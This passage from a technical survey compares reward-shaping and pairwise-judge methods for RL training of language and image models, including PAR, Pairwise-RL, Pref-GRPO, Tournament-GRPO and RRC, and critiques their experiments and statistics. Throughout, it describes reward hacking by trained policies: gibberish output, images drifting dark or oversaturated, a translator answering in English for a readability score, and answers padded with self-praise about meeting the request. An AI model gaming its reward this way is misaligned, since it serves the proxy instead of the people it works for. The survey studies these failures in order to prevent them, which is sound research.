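As of October 2026, there seems to be no published independent replication of the PPO result and no test of PAR with human raters. One later study, *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), uses PAR as a baseline, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained using GRPO. The study's own method looks for answers whose internal representations suggest an update in a different direction from the rest of the batch, and replaces them with other answers to the same prompt.

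On HH-RLHF, with scores from a public reward model called ArmoRM, they had Qwen-MAX compare answers in both orders and report a score from 0 to 1:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| GRPO with the raw score | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| GRPO with PAR | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| PF-PPO, which filters the answers used for training | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 |

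PAR improved on the raw score by about 0.01 on both models. Zhou and colleagues describe PAR as the strongest of the earlier methods on the smaller model, but PF-PPO scores higher in their table on both. Ordinary GRPO nearly doubled the starting score and showed no sign of collapse at the end of training, so PAR was again tested where there was little hacking to prevent.

In the paper's mathematics experiment, the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any increasing function f of a binary reward, including a sigmoid, is the linear change ar + b, where a = f(1) − f(0) and b = f(0). GRPO's normalization removes this change completely, so PAR and ordinary GRPO should produce the same advantages. Their average accuracies were 39.33 and 39.81 on the smaller model, and 54.97 and 54.78 on the larger one. The paper doesn't discuss it, but these gaps of 0.2 to 0.5 points between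 runs that should be equivalent give a rough idea of how much chance affects such comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. Corrupting 5% of the mathematics rewards lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.8 points both with and without PAR, as the same argument predicts. On HH-RLHF, they gave the corrupted answers the highest or lowest reward in their group. With 10% of rewards corrupted, the final proxy reward was 0.0814 with PAR and 0.0808 without it. PAR offers little protection against errors like these, which put an answer on the wrong side of its group without giving it an unusually large score.

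Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, studied a method closely related to PAR. They use the reward to steer the model's choice of each token, without changing its weights. Assuming that the reward model's scores are correct, they derive which reward between 0 and a fixed bound would most raise the average true score under a KL penalty. This reward is a step function that gives the full amount to answers scoring above a threshold and nothing to those below. The threshold equals the average score that the policy reaches after optimizing that same reward, so it lies above the starting model's average.

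In practice they soften the step into a sigmoid. Using Qwen3-8B and a dataset of Reddit questions, they compared their sigmoid with one centered on the mean score of ten answers from the starting model. This alternative is close to PAR but averages the scores before applying the curve. Under one steering method, the average score was 3.26 with the raw reward, 3.30 with the mean-centered sigmoid and 3.40 with their own threshold. Under another, the averages were 3.10, 3.18 and 3.37. The reward model that guided the answers also produced these scores, so the higher scores could come from hacking. GPT-4 judged the new method against the raw reward and two linear scalings, but not against the mean-centered sigmoid.

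These results raise the possibility that PAR puts the steepest part of its curve too low. The log-sigmoid reward uses a higher reference score, at the 85th percentile, and had the highest peak in Fu and colleagues' study. But it led the next method by only 1.7 points, and its curve also differs from PAR's.

### Model size and the choice of judge

The largest model in any of these PAR experiments has 8 billion parameters, and results for other remedies suggest caution about extending the PAR findings to larger models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a different method, SignCert-PO, on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge. With a policy of 1 billion parameters, SignCert-PO won 78.5% of comparisons, while Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, won 28.6%. With a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, the gap nearly disappeared, with win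 rates of 89.0% and 87.3%. Size may not be the only cause, because the larger experiment used a single random seed and different preference labels.

In the same paper, the win rate depended heavily on the judge. Three judges evaluated the same checkpoints of the small policy and gave SignCert-PO win rates of 43.7%, 60.0% and 78.5%, though all three ranked it above Dr.GRPO. Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for every win rate and benchmark score, so another judge might well change PAR's 70.8% by more than its lead over min-max scaling. The choice of judge is much less likely to explain the collapse of the raw-score policy, whose answers were obviously nonsense.

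## Can a judge that compares answers replace the score?

PAR scores two answers separately and turns the difference into a probability. This assumes that one number per answer captures everything that matters in a comparison. A comparison judge drops the assumption, and its estimate has the more general form

$$p(y \succ y^* \mid x) = \sigma\big(z(x, y, y^*)\big)$$

where y* is the reference answer and z can be any function of both answers. PAR is the special case in which z = r(x, y) − r(x, y*). If two proofs are identical up to the fifth line, a judge can concentrate on the line where they part. A reward model has to score each proof without knowing which line will decide the comparison.

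### Teaching a judge to ignore the order

Pairwise-RL, which Xu and colleagues developed at ByteDance, uses such a judge in a PPO run. The judge answers "yes" or "no", so z is its raw output for "yes" minus its raw output for "no". They trained the judge on 261,760 human comparisons.

To reduce the judge's bias towards one position, they put each pair into a training batch twice, once in each order, and added a penalty for inconsistent verdicts:

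$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pos}} = \big(p(\text{yes} \mid y \succ y^*) - p(\text{no} \mid y^* \succ y)\big)^2$$

The first term is the chance of a "yes" when the question is whether y beats y*, and the second is the chance of a "no" when the question is reversed. The penalty has a weight of only 0.1 because Xu and colleagues wanted to leave some difference between the two positions.

The reward is the average over the two orders, which removes much of the remaining bias. Suppose the new answer deserves 0.6, but the judge adds 0.1 to the chances of whichever answer comes first. The new answer gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so the average is still 0.6. If the judge always picked the first answer, every new answer would get 0.5, and the policy could not learn from it. If the two answers are identical, both questions are the same, so the chances of "yes" and "no" add up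 to 1 and the average is exactly 0.5.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, corrected for answer order in a different kind of judge, which writes a critique and then scores each of two answers from 0 to 10. They took example critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time, and kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, giving more weight to correct verdicts for the position it favored less often. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favor the first answer, correct verdicts for the first answer get a weight of 0.8 and those for the second get 1.2. The judge's average preference for one position faded even without these weights, but the weights made it vary less from batch to batch.

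### A critic that cannot see the opponent

PPO's critic predicts the reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. In Pairwise-RL, the reward also depends on a reference answer that isn't shown to the policy. Two equally good answers might get rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 because the first is compared with an excellent reference answer and the second with a poor one. If the critic predicts 0.5 for both, PPO discourages the first answer and reinforces the second.

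One of the two solutions Xu and colleagues tried was to add the reference answer to the critic's input. They worried that this would bias the updates, since the critic would know something the policy doesn't, but the worry seems overstated. Subtracting a prediction from the reward leaves the average update unchanged as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the token under evaluation. Adding the reference answer doesn't break this condition, because the answer exists before the policy writes anything. An inaccurate critic can still bias PPO's updates, but this is true whether or not it sees the reference answer.

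The other solution keeps the reference answer hidden and gives the critic an easier target. Xu and colleagues trained a single-answer reward model to imitate the judge, so that the difference between its scores for two answers would match the judge's probability. The critic learned to predict this model's scores, while the policy still learned from the judge.

Showing the critic the reference answer worked better. In tests on a smaller model, this method scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher in reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and language, and 0.4 lower in instruction following. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation step, because the judge can compare two texts directly and the imitator can't. Their formula for that step may also have contributed. For two identical answers, the judge's probability is 0.5 but the difference between their scores is 0, so no model that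 scores one answer at a time can match the target as the paper defines it.

GRPO avoids most of this problem. If the judge compares all the answers in a group with the same reference answer, subtracting the group's average reward removes much of the effect of that reference's quality.

### Pairwise-RL against standard PPO

The main experiment used an in-house model with 70 billion parameters. The first row shows the overall result on ByteDance's internal tests, and the other rows show results on public benchmarks.

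| Test | Standard PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
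| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

Scores rose by an average of 1.1 points on the eight public benchmarks. On the internal tests, scores rose most on basic language tasks, by 3.0 points, and fell by 0.4 points on science and engineering questions.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but they don't plot the proxy reward against true quality, so their results don't show why the final model is somewhat better. Pairwise-RL also differs from standard PPO in its judge, its bounded reward, its use of a reference answer and its better-informed critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. An obvious control would be PAR with the same reference answer. Xu and colleagues give PAR's formula next to their own but report no run that uses it. Some or all of the 1.1 points could therefore come from features that PAR already has.

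### Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, Xu and colleagues' judge picked the preferred answer 69.5% of the time, and an ordinary reward model did so 65.8% of the time. On unfamiliar prompts, the judge scored 74.4% and the reward model 70.9%. The two were about equal on RewardBench, an easier public test. Some of the judge's advantage comes from asking it twice, once with each answer first. When asked only once, its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts was either 74.4% or 70.5%, depending on which answer came first, and the lower figure is no better than the reward model's.

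Jia and colleagues found the opposite. Their judge, which read both answers together, was right on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for their single-answer reward model. The reward model had far more data, about 200,000 comparisons against roughly 10,000 for the judge. They also had to stop training the judge early, because a filter that removed prompts the judge always or never got right was discarding over 95% of them.

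A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgment. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the critiques that judges write before choosing. They report that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and 44% for one judge with 7 billion parameters. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match a human critic's main points, so some of these critiques may have made different points that were also sound.

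Theory gives a more precise account of when differences help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a scorer that learns from numerical ratings of several answers to each prompt. It can fit the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. They assume that the true rating has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x)$$

Here f is the part the scorer can learn, and b is a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally. If answers to a hard prompt earn 2 and 3 while answers to an easy one earn 8 and 9, a scorer fitted to the ratings must also account for the six-point gap between the prompts. If it can't, it may score the answers less accurately. Subtracting one answer's rating from the other's cancels b, leaving a difference of 1 for both prompts.

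Differences also discard information. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are equally polite, comparing them reveals little about the value of politeness, but ratings of answers to different prompts can still reveal it. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear scorers neither method always has the better error bound. In one simulation where informative comparisons were rare, fitting ratings was slightly better when b was zero. Fitting differences was better once b was half as large as the useful signal, and its advantage grew as b increased.

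Linear scorers were then trained on a language model's internal representations of its answers, using 800 prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. Scorers fitted to differences in ratings chose better answers for all three reward models once there were at least 64 rated answers per prompt. With 512 answers per prompt, they reduced the shortfall from the best available answer by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Preference datasets usually have far fewer answers per prompt. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, ranked between four and nine.

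Both of Lee and colleagues' methods produce a model that scores one answer at a time, so these results aren't evidence that a comparison judge is better than an ordinary reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only differences between scores, so a standard reward model gets the benefit of removing b even though it scores each answer separately.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and question whether training needs pairs at all. Their requirement is order consistency, which means that the learned scores must rank answers as the true reward does:

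$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

A classifier can aim for this by predicting from one answer alone whether it won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues compared such classifiers with Bradley-Terry models by using their scores to pick the best of 500 answers. A stronger reward model supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. In human data, the share of wrong labels is probably higher than that. If InstructGPT's labelers erred independently, their 73% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time.

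Order consistency is enough for picking the best of 500 answers, but a preference-based reward also depends on the size of the probability the judge assigns. A judge that always assigns the better answer a probability of 0.51 and one that always assigns it 0.99 are both perfectly accurate, but PPO would train different policies from them. Xu and colleagues argue that their judge is better calibrated, but the results they report for it are accuracies, which don't measure calibration.

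### Choosing the reference answer

As with PAR, the policy learns most when the reference answer is close in quality to its own answers. If two answers would score 1 and 2 on an ordinary reward model, their chances of winning are 0.38 and 0.62 against a reference answer that scores 1.5. Both chances are above 0.99 against a reference that scores −5 and below 0.01 against one that scores 8, so in either case the better answer earns almost no extra reward.

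Xu and colleagues call the reference the "ground truth", but it comes from the starting model. They sample n answers to each prompt and keep the one that a single-answer reward model scores highest, so Pairwise-RL still depends on such a model. They tested several values of n on a smaller policy:

| Reference answer | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
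| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better reference answers helped up to n = 30, after which results declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model's unreliability at very high scores, the same weakness PAR is meant to avoid. The best of 30 answers is also hard to beat. If the judge ranked answers exactly as the reward model did, a new answer from the starting model would beat the best of 30 only once in 31 tries on average.

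The result for the worst of five is more surprising, since a bad reference answer did better than a random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency of a single sample, which may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a reward of 0.7 means something different each time. The worst of five is more consistently bad. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the lowest of five scores is about two-thirds that of a single score. The explanation is plausible, but the whole table spans only 2.5 points, and the differences between neighboring rows may be noise.

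A fixed reference answer also gets easier to beat as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues considered replacing it with the best answer from an earlier round, but found that that answer too became outdated quickly. *Writing-Zero* instead samples 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and picks one at random as the reference, so the reference improves along with the policy. Each answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and every other answer gets −1.

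A randomly chosen opponent can still be unusually good or bad. If it lost to every other answer, nearly every answer would get an advantage of 1, and training would reinforce whatever the policy had just written. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a prompt if its average advantage is above 0.6 or below -0.6, which keeps only groups with between 4 and 12 wins.

They compared this method with GRPO on raw scores, training both policies from Qwen3-32B-Base, an open model that had not been fine-tuned on example answers. The raw-score policy began producing gibberish. It scored 2.83 on an in-house writing test, compared with 3.84 for the policy trained with the judge. On average, its answers included 417 units of text explaining how well they met the request, compared with 58 for the other policy. These results also count against Fu and colleagues' suggestion that GRPO's normalization prevents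 reward hacking.

The less accurate judge produced the better policy, so accuracy on stored pairs isn't enough to tell which reward is better for training. The cause could be the judge, the simple reward of 1 or −1, or the filter, because the experiment changed all three at once. The advantage was much smaller when both methods started from a fine-tuned model. Human raters preferred the judge-trained policy's answer in 28 cases and the raw-score policy's in 18, with 120 ties. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

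### The cost in judge calls

With a single reference answer, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of answers, G. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, a difference that *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes as the main computational obstacle to using pairwise feedback with GRPO. For 16 answers to one prompt, the numbers are:

| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
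|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, raw score | 16 | Not needed |
| Judge with a separate reference answer | 16 | 32 |
| Judge with a reference answer from the group | 15 | 30 |
| Judge comparing every pair | 120 | 240 |

PAR adds one reward-model call for each reference answer, and developers can store those scores. Pairwise-RL's best setting samples and scores 30 answers per prompt to find the reference, but developers only need to do this once.

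Comparing two answers also takes more computation than scoring one. Pairwise-RL limits prompts and answers to about 2,000 tokens each, so an ordinary reward model processes at most 4,000 tokens per answer. The judge processes each pair in both orders, with up to 6,000 tokens per order and 12,000 in total. A judge that writes critiques has to generate text as well, and running it several times brings limited gains. With eight votes per pair, the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' judge on creative writing rose from 57.5% to 59.2%. Using two votes during policy training raised the final in-house score from 3.84 to 3.86.

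Because of these drawbacks, *IRPM* (2026) returns to generative judges that rate one answer at a time, but still trains them on comparisons.

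## What happens when answers are rewarded for beating each other?

Pref-GRPO and similar methods reward each answer with its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. If the verdicts on eight answers form a consistent ranking, GRPO's advantages range from −1.53 for the worst answer to 1.53 for the best, no matter how much better one answer is than another.

### Small gaps and large advantages

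Wang and colleagues developed Pref-GRPO in August 2025 because training image models with GRPO on ordinary reward scores visibly degraded the images. With the reward model UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while their scores kept rising. With another, HPSv2, the colors became badly oversaturated around step 160.

Wang and colleagues trace both failures to GRPO's division by σ_r, the standard deviation of the group's scores. Images for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly equal scores, so σ_r is tiny, and dividing by it turns small differences in score into large advantages. They call this an illusory advantage and conclude that the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ_r.

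That conclusion is only half right, because the gaps between scores shrink along with σ_r. Unless all the scores are equal, the mean squared advantage in a group is always 1, so updates don't grow when scores cluster together. Updates should shrink when the gaps are mostly error, but they don't, so the policy learns from the reward model's errors as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

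Win rates don't solve this problem, as two groups of four images show:

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50, 3.51, 3.52, 3.53 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3.50, 3.51, 3.52, 6.00 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

In the first group, the scores and the win rates (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) are both evenly spaced, so they give identical advantages. In the second, using the win rate lowers the outlier's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34, which helps if its score of 6.00 comes from an exploit. But it also spreads out the advantages of the other three images, whose raw scores are nearly equal. The advantage of the image that scored 3.52 rises from −0.57 to 0.45 because that image scored 0.01 and 0.02 higher than two others.

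Wang and colleagues also argue that win rates vary more within a group than clustered scores do. This is true, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the extra variance. They also point out that HPSv2, whose scores cluster more tightly, caused problems sooner than UnifiedReward, but this may be because HPSv2 is less accurate at judging images.

### The win rate or the judge?

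Pref-GRPO changes both the reward and the judge, and Wang and colleagues ran an experiment to separate their effects. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. One run used UnifiedReward's scores directly. Another turned those scores into win rates by counting how many of the other images each one outscored. The Pref-GRPO run used verdicts from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images at a time.

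| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the comparison judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The same paper introduces UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade how well images match the details of a prompt. GenEval is an older, similar test. Switching from scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and switching judges added another 5.14. On GenEval, the gains were 0.85 and 2.40.

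Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilizing factor, because their sample images drift towards darkness much less once scores are converted to win rates. The win rate could make training steadier even if the better judge provides most of the measured gain. Converting the scores doesn't reduce the amplification of small gaps, so the drift is more likely weaker because win rates limit outliers.

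The benchmark numbers show surprisingly little damage from reward hacking. The policies trained on UnifiedReward and HPSv2 scores both beat the starting model on all four measures of image quality, three of which were not used in training. Either these measures miss defects that are obvious to people, or the results come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the damage.

Pref-GRPO also held up well when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. Its UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the raw-score run. One would expect this from the arithmetic. If an image's win rate is w, random reversals change its expected value to

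$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$$

This is a linear change, which GRPO cancels on average. But a judge that prefers dark images errs in the same direction every time, so its errors don't average out. The test therefore shows robustness to careless judging, which is much easier to achieve than robustness to exploitation.

These results may not carry over to text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey (Liu, He and Li, 2026), describes reward models for images as more prone to reward hacking. Pref-GRPO also generates all eight images for a prompt from the same initial noise, which probably makes them more alike than eight separately sampled texts, and their scores closer together.

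### Adding a second reward

The wider spread of win rates matters when training adds another reward before GRPO normalizes the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the largest variance then dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total.

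In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and earned 0.99 for readability. Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding them. GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting translations to the starting model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

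Language models often receive a format reward of 1 for answers with the required layout and 0 for the rest. If half the answers in a group get the layout wrong, this reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so they would hardly affect the total reward. The win rates of eight ranked answers have a standard deviation of 0.33, which is large enough to affect it. Wang and colleagues are right that a larger variance helps here, though normalizing the judge's raw scores separately from the format reward would have a similar effect.

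### Knockout tournaments for long reports

Yang and colleagues introduced Tournament-GRPO in May 2026 to train a language model that searches the web and writes long research answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt in advance, and the judge used them throughout training.

The reward for eight answers to a prompt comes from these steps:

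1. The training code shuffles the answers and splits them into groups of two or four.
2. The judge picks one winner from each pair, or two from each group of four.
3. Each winner gets a point and goes through to the next round. The tournament ends when one answer is left, or two in the version with groups of four.
4. The code repeats the whole tournament M times with new draws and adds up the points.
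5. It rescales the points so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds a format reward.

A knockout in pairs takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls and gives the eight answers 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. These points depend heavily on the luck of the draw. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the second-best answer has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best one in the first round and getting nothing. Repeating the tournament evens out the luck, but the average points still differ from win rates. The best answer would average 3 points per tournament and the second-best 1.43, whereas their win rates would be 1 and 0.86, so a knockout gives the top answer a much larger share of the credit than win rates would.

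Yang and colleagues compared this with individual scores and with win rates from all 28 pairs. The table shows some of the results on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks. The judge used in training also graded these results.

| Training reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 32.13 | – |
| One score per answer, GRPO | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
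| One score per answer, Dr. GRPO | 8 | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is the difference in win rate between its best tournament and all pairs at step 1,100. The strongest baseline was GDPO, which normalizes each criterion's score separately, and the best tournament beat it by 4.38 points. The 4.52-point gain also compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single all-pairs run. On average, the ten settings beat all pairs by about one point, scoring 51.8 against 50.6 at step 1,100 and 47.1 against 46.3 at step 600.

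Even that is uncertain, because each setting had only one training run. For groups of four, the score at step 1,100 was 53.64 with two repeats, 46.04 with three and 55.09 with eight. Extra repeats should only make the ranking more reliable, so these swings suggest that chance can change a result by several points.

The case for comparing answers at all is somewhat stronger. At step 600, all-pairs win rates beat the best method based on individual scores by 3.5 points, but GDPO had caught up by step 1,100. This suggests that some of the weakness of individual scores comes from how GRPO combines them, as Ichihara and colleagues' analysis would predict.

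These runs also offer some support for Wang and colleagues' concern about tiny standard deviations. With one score per answer, ordinary GRPO fell back to the starting model's level by step 1,100. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, improved slowly and only slightly, and never came close to the methods that compare answers.

To check whether the policies had only learned what the training judge rewards, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, regrade the checkpoints from step 600. All four knockout settings they included scored higher than every baseline, with 38.6 to 43.1 points against 35.5 for all pairs. But the setting with three repeats, which had clearly done best under the training judge, came third of the four. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, one of the four settings beat the all-pairs win rate by 0.85 points, and the others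 were slightly below it.

The knockout's lead over comparing every pair is odd, because a knockout uses fewer comparisons and so should give a less accurate ranking. *ArenaRL* (2026), which compares five tournament layouts for training AI agents, treats the all-pairs ranking as the "gold standard" for judging the others, and its only criticism is the number of comparisons that ranking needs. If the knockout's lead is real, the extra credit for the top answer might explain it. Adding a first-place bonus to all-pairs win rates would be a simple way to check.

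### Counting wins when the judge reasons first

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes ranking-based reward construction, which addresses a problem specific to judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A common way to get a reward from such a judge is to take the probability it assigns to the verdict that the new answer is better. After the judge has written several paragraphs in favor of the new answer, that probability is often close to 1, whether the answer won narrowly or easily. The researchers found that 88.3% of the probabilities from a related judge, which rates one answer at a time, were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

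RRC counts wins instead of using the probabilities. In one version, called self-competitive ranking, each answer competes with the others in its group. If the verdicts contradict each other, an extra step searches for the ranking that agrees with as many of them as possible. In the other version, called anchor-guided ranking, each answer competes with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that a reference model wrote before training.

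The main experiments used eight answers per prompt and eight anchors. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a model of the same size trained on about 40,500 human comparisons. GPT-5 graded AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, where the opponent was an older GPT-4 model.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | – |
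| Ordinary reward model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 h |
| Judge's probability, one opponent | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

The run with one opponent already used a preference-based reward, since the judge compared each answer with the one the policy would give if it always picked the most likely token. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that several opponents are better than one.

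RRC's advantage doesn't seem to come from more computation. With a smaller judge, Wang, Zhu and colleagues spent as many judge calls on a single opponent as RRC spends on all of its opponents. The policy trained with the single opponent scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with a majority vote and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while the two versions of RRC scored 36.4 and 35.8. This makes sense, because repeating one comparison eight times only makes its result more reliable, while comparing an answer with eight opponents shows more precisely how good it is.

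These results are only weak evidence about reward hacking, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a validation set graded by an outside model, which would hide any later collapse. In Fu and colleagues' study of PAR, choosing the best checkpoint removed most of the differences between methods. Here the differences remained, so RRC may improve the best model a run can produce, which PAR did not.

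They also tested how many points each win should be worth. Values from 0.05 to 0.5 gave similar results, while values above 1 made the policy worse. The paper suggests that large rewards amplify noise, but GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies every reward. The format reward may explain the result better. If each win is worth 10 points, a badly formatted answer that wins one more comparison than a well-formatted one gets a higher total, so training puts little pressure on the policy to keep to the format.

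### Moving and fixed opponents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues prefer anchors because the other opponents improve with the policy. An answer that wins five of its seven comparisons early in training might win only two later, even though it is no worse. They argue that this change in opponents makes training less stable. In most of their main results, anchors did at least as well as opponents from the group, but the differences were often about a point or less.

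Fixed opponents have a drawback too, because a good policy eventually beats them all. Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of beating each anchor, independently of the other comparisons. In 53% of groups, all eight answers would then beat all eight anchors and get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing about which answer is best. Opponents from the group don't become too easy, which is also part of the appeal of self-play, where a policy trains against itself. New anchors from a recent checkpoint would help, but they would also change the standard the policy is trained against.

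### What the comparisons cost

Doubling the group makes comparing every pair about four times as expensive, while the cost of knockouts and anchors only doubles:

| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 120 | 496 | 2,016 |
| One knockout in pairs | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| Three knockouts in pairs | 21 | 45 | 93 | 189 |
| Eight fixed anchors | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

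The *RRC* paper presents anchors as requiring less computation than comparing every pair, but with its default settings they need more than twice as many comparisons. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are fewer than (G − 1)/2 of them, where G is the number of answers. For eight answers, that means three or fewer anchors. The paper also states that the computation needed to compare every pair grows with G log G, but its own formula grows with G².

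The number of calls does not predict training time well. Training with eight anchors was faster than training with win rates from the group, even though it required more comparisons. In Pref-GRPO, going from 8 to 16 images per prompt raised the number of comparisons in each step from 112 to 480, but comparison time only rose from 7 to 22 seconds, because the judge processes many comparisons at once. Scoring 16 images individually took 5 seconds. These counts correspond to one call per pair, without a second call in the reverse order.

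For long reports, the extra time was much greater. Training with individual scores took Yang and colleagues an average of 11.5 hours, compared with 88.6 hours for all pairs and 67.8 for three knockouts. A single knockout took 59.7 hours, although it needs only seven calls per prompt, one fewer than scoring each of the eight answers individually. Each knockout call has to cover two long reports, and later rounds can't start until the earlier ones finish, but this may not explain the whole difference.

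Researchers from Tencent's Hunyuan team helped write *Pref-GRPO*, and researchers from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu worked on *Tournament-GRPO*. This doesn't show that either company has trained a product with win rates, but groups of eight are small enough to make doing so practical.

### A poor group still has a winner

The main limit of these rewards is that they compare an answer only with others from the same policy. Suppose all eight answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose. The judge still has to rank them, so the most convincing one may get an advantage of 1.53, the same as the best of eight excellent answers would get. The worst of the excellent answers would get −1.53, and training would make it less likely. Rescaling the points can have a similar effect. In one group that Yang and colleagues describe, the top answer had won only three of a possible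 six points, and rescaling gave it the full reward of 1.

GRPO with raw scores shares much of this problem, because its advantages are relative too. But if a program that checks mathematical answers gives all eight answers a score of 0, the advantages are also 0 and the prompt has no effect on the policy. A judge that must pick a winner would still reward the most plausible wrong answer.

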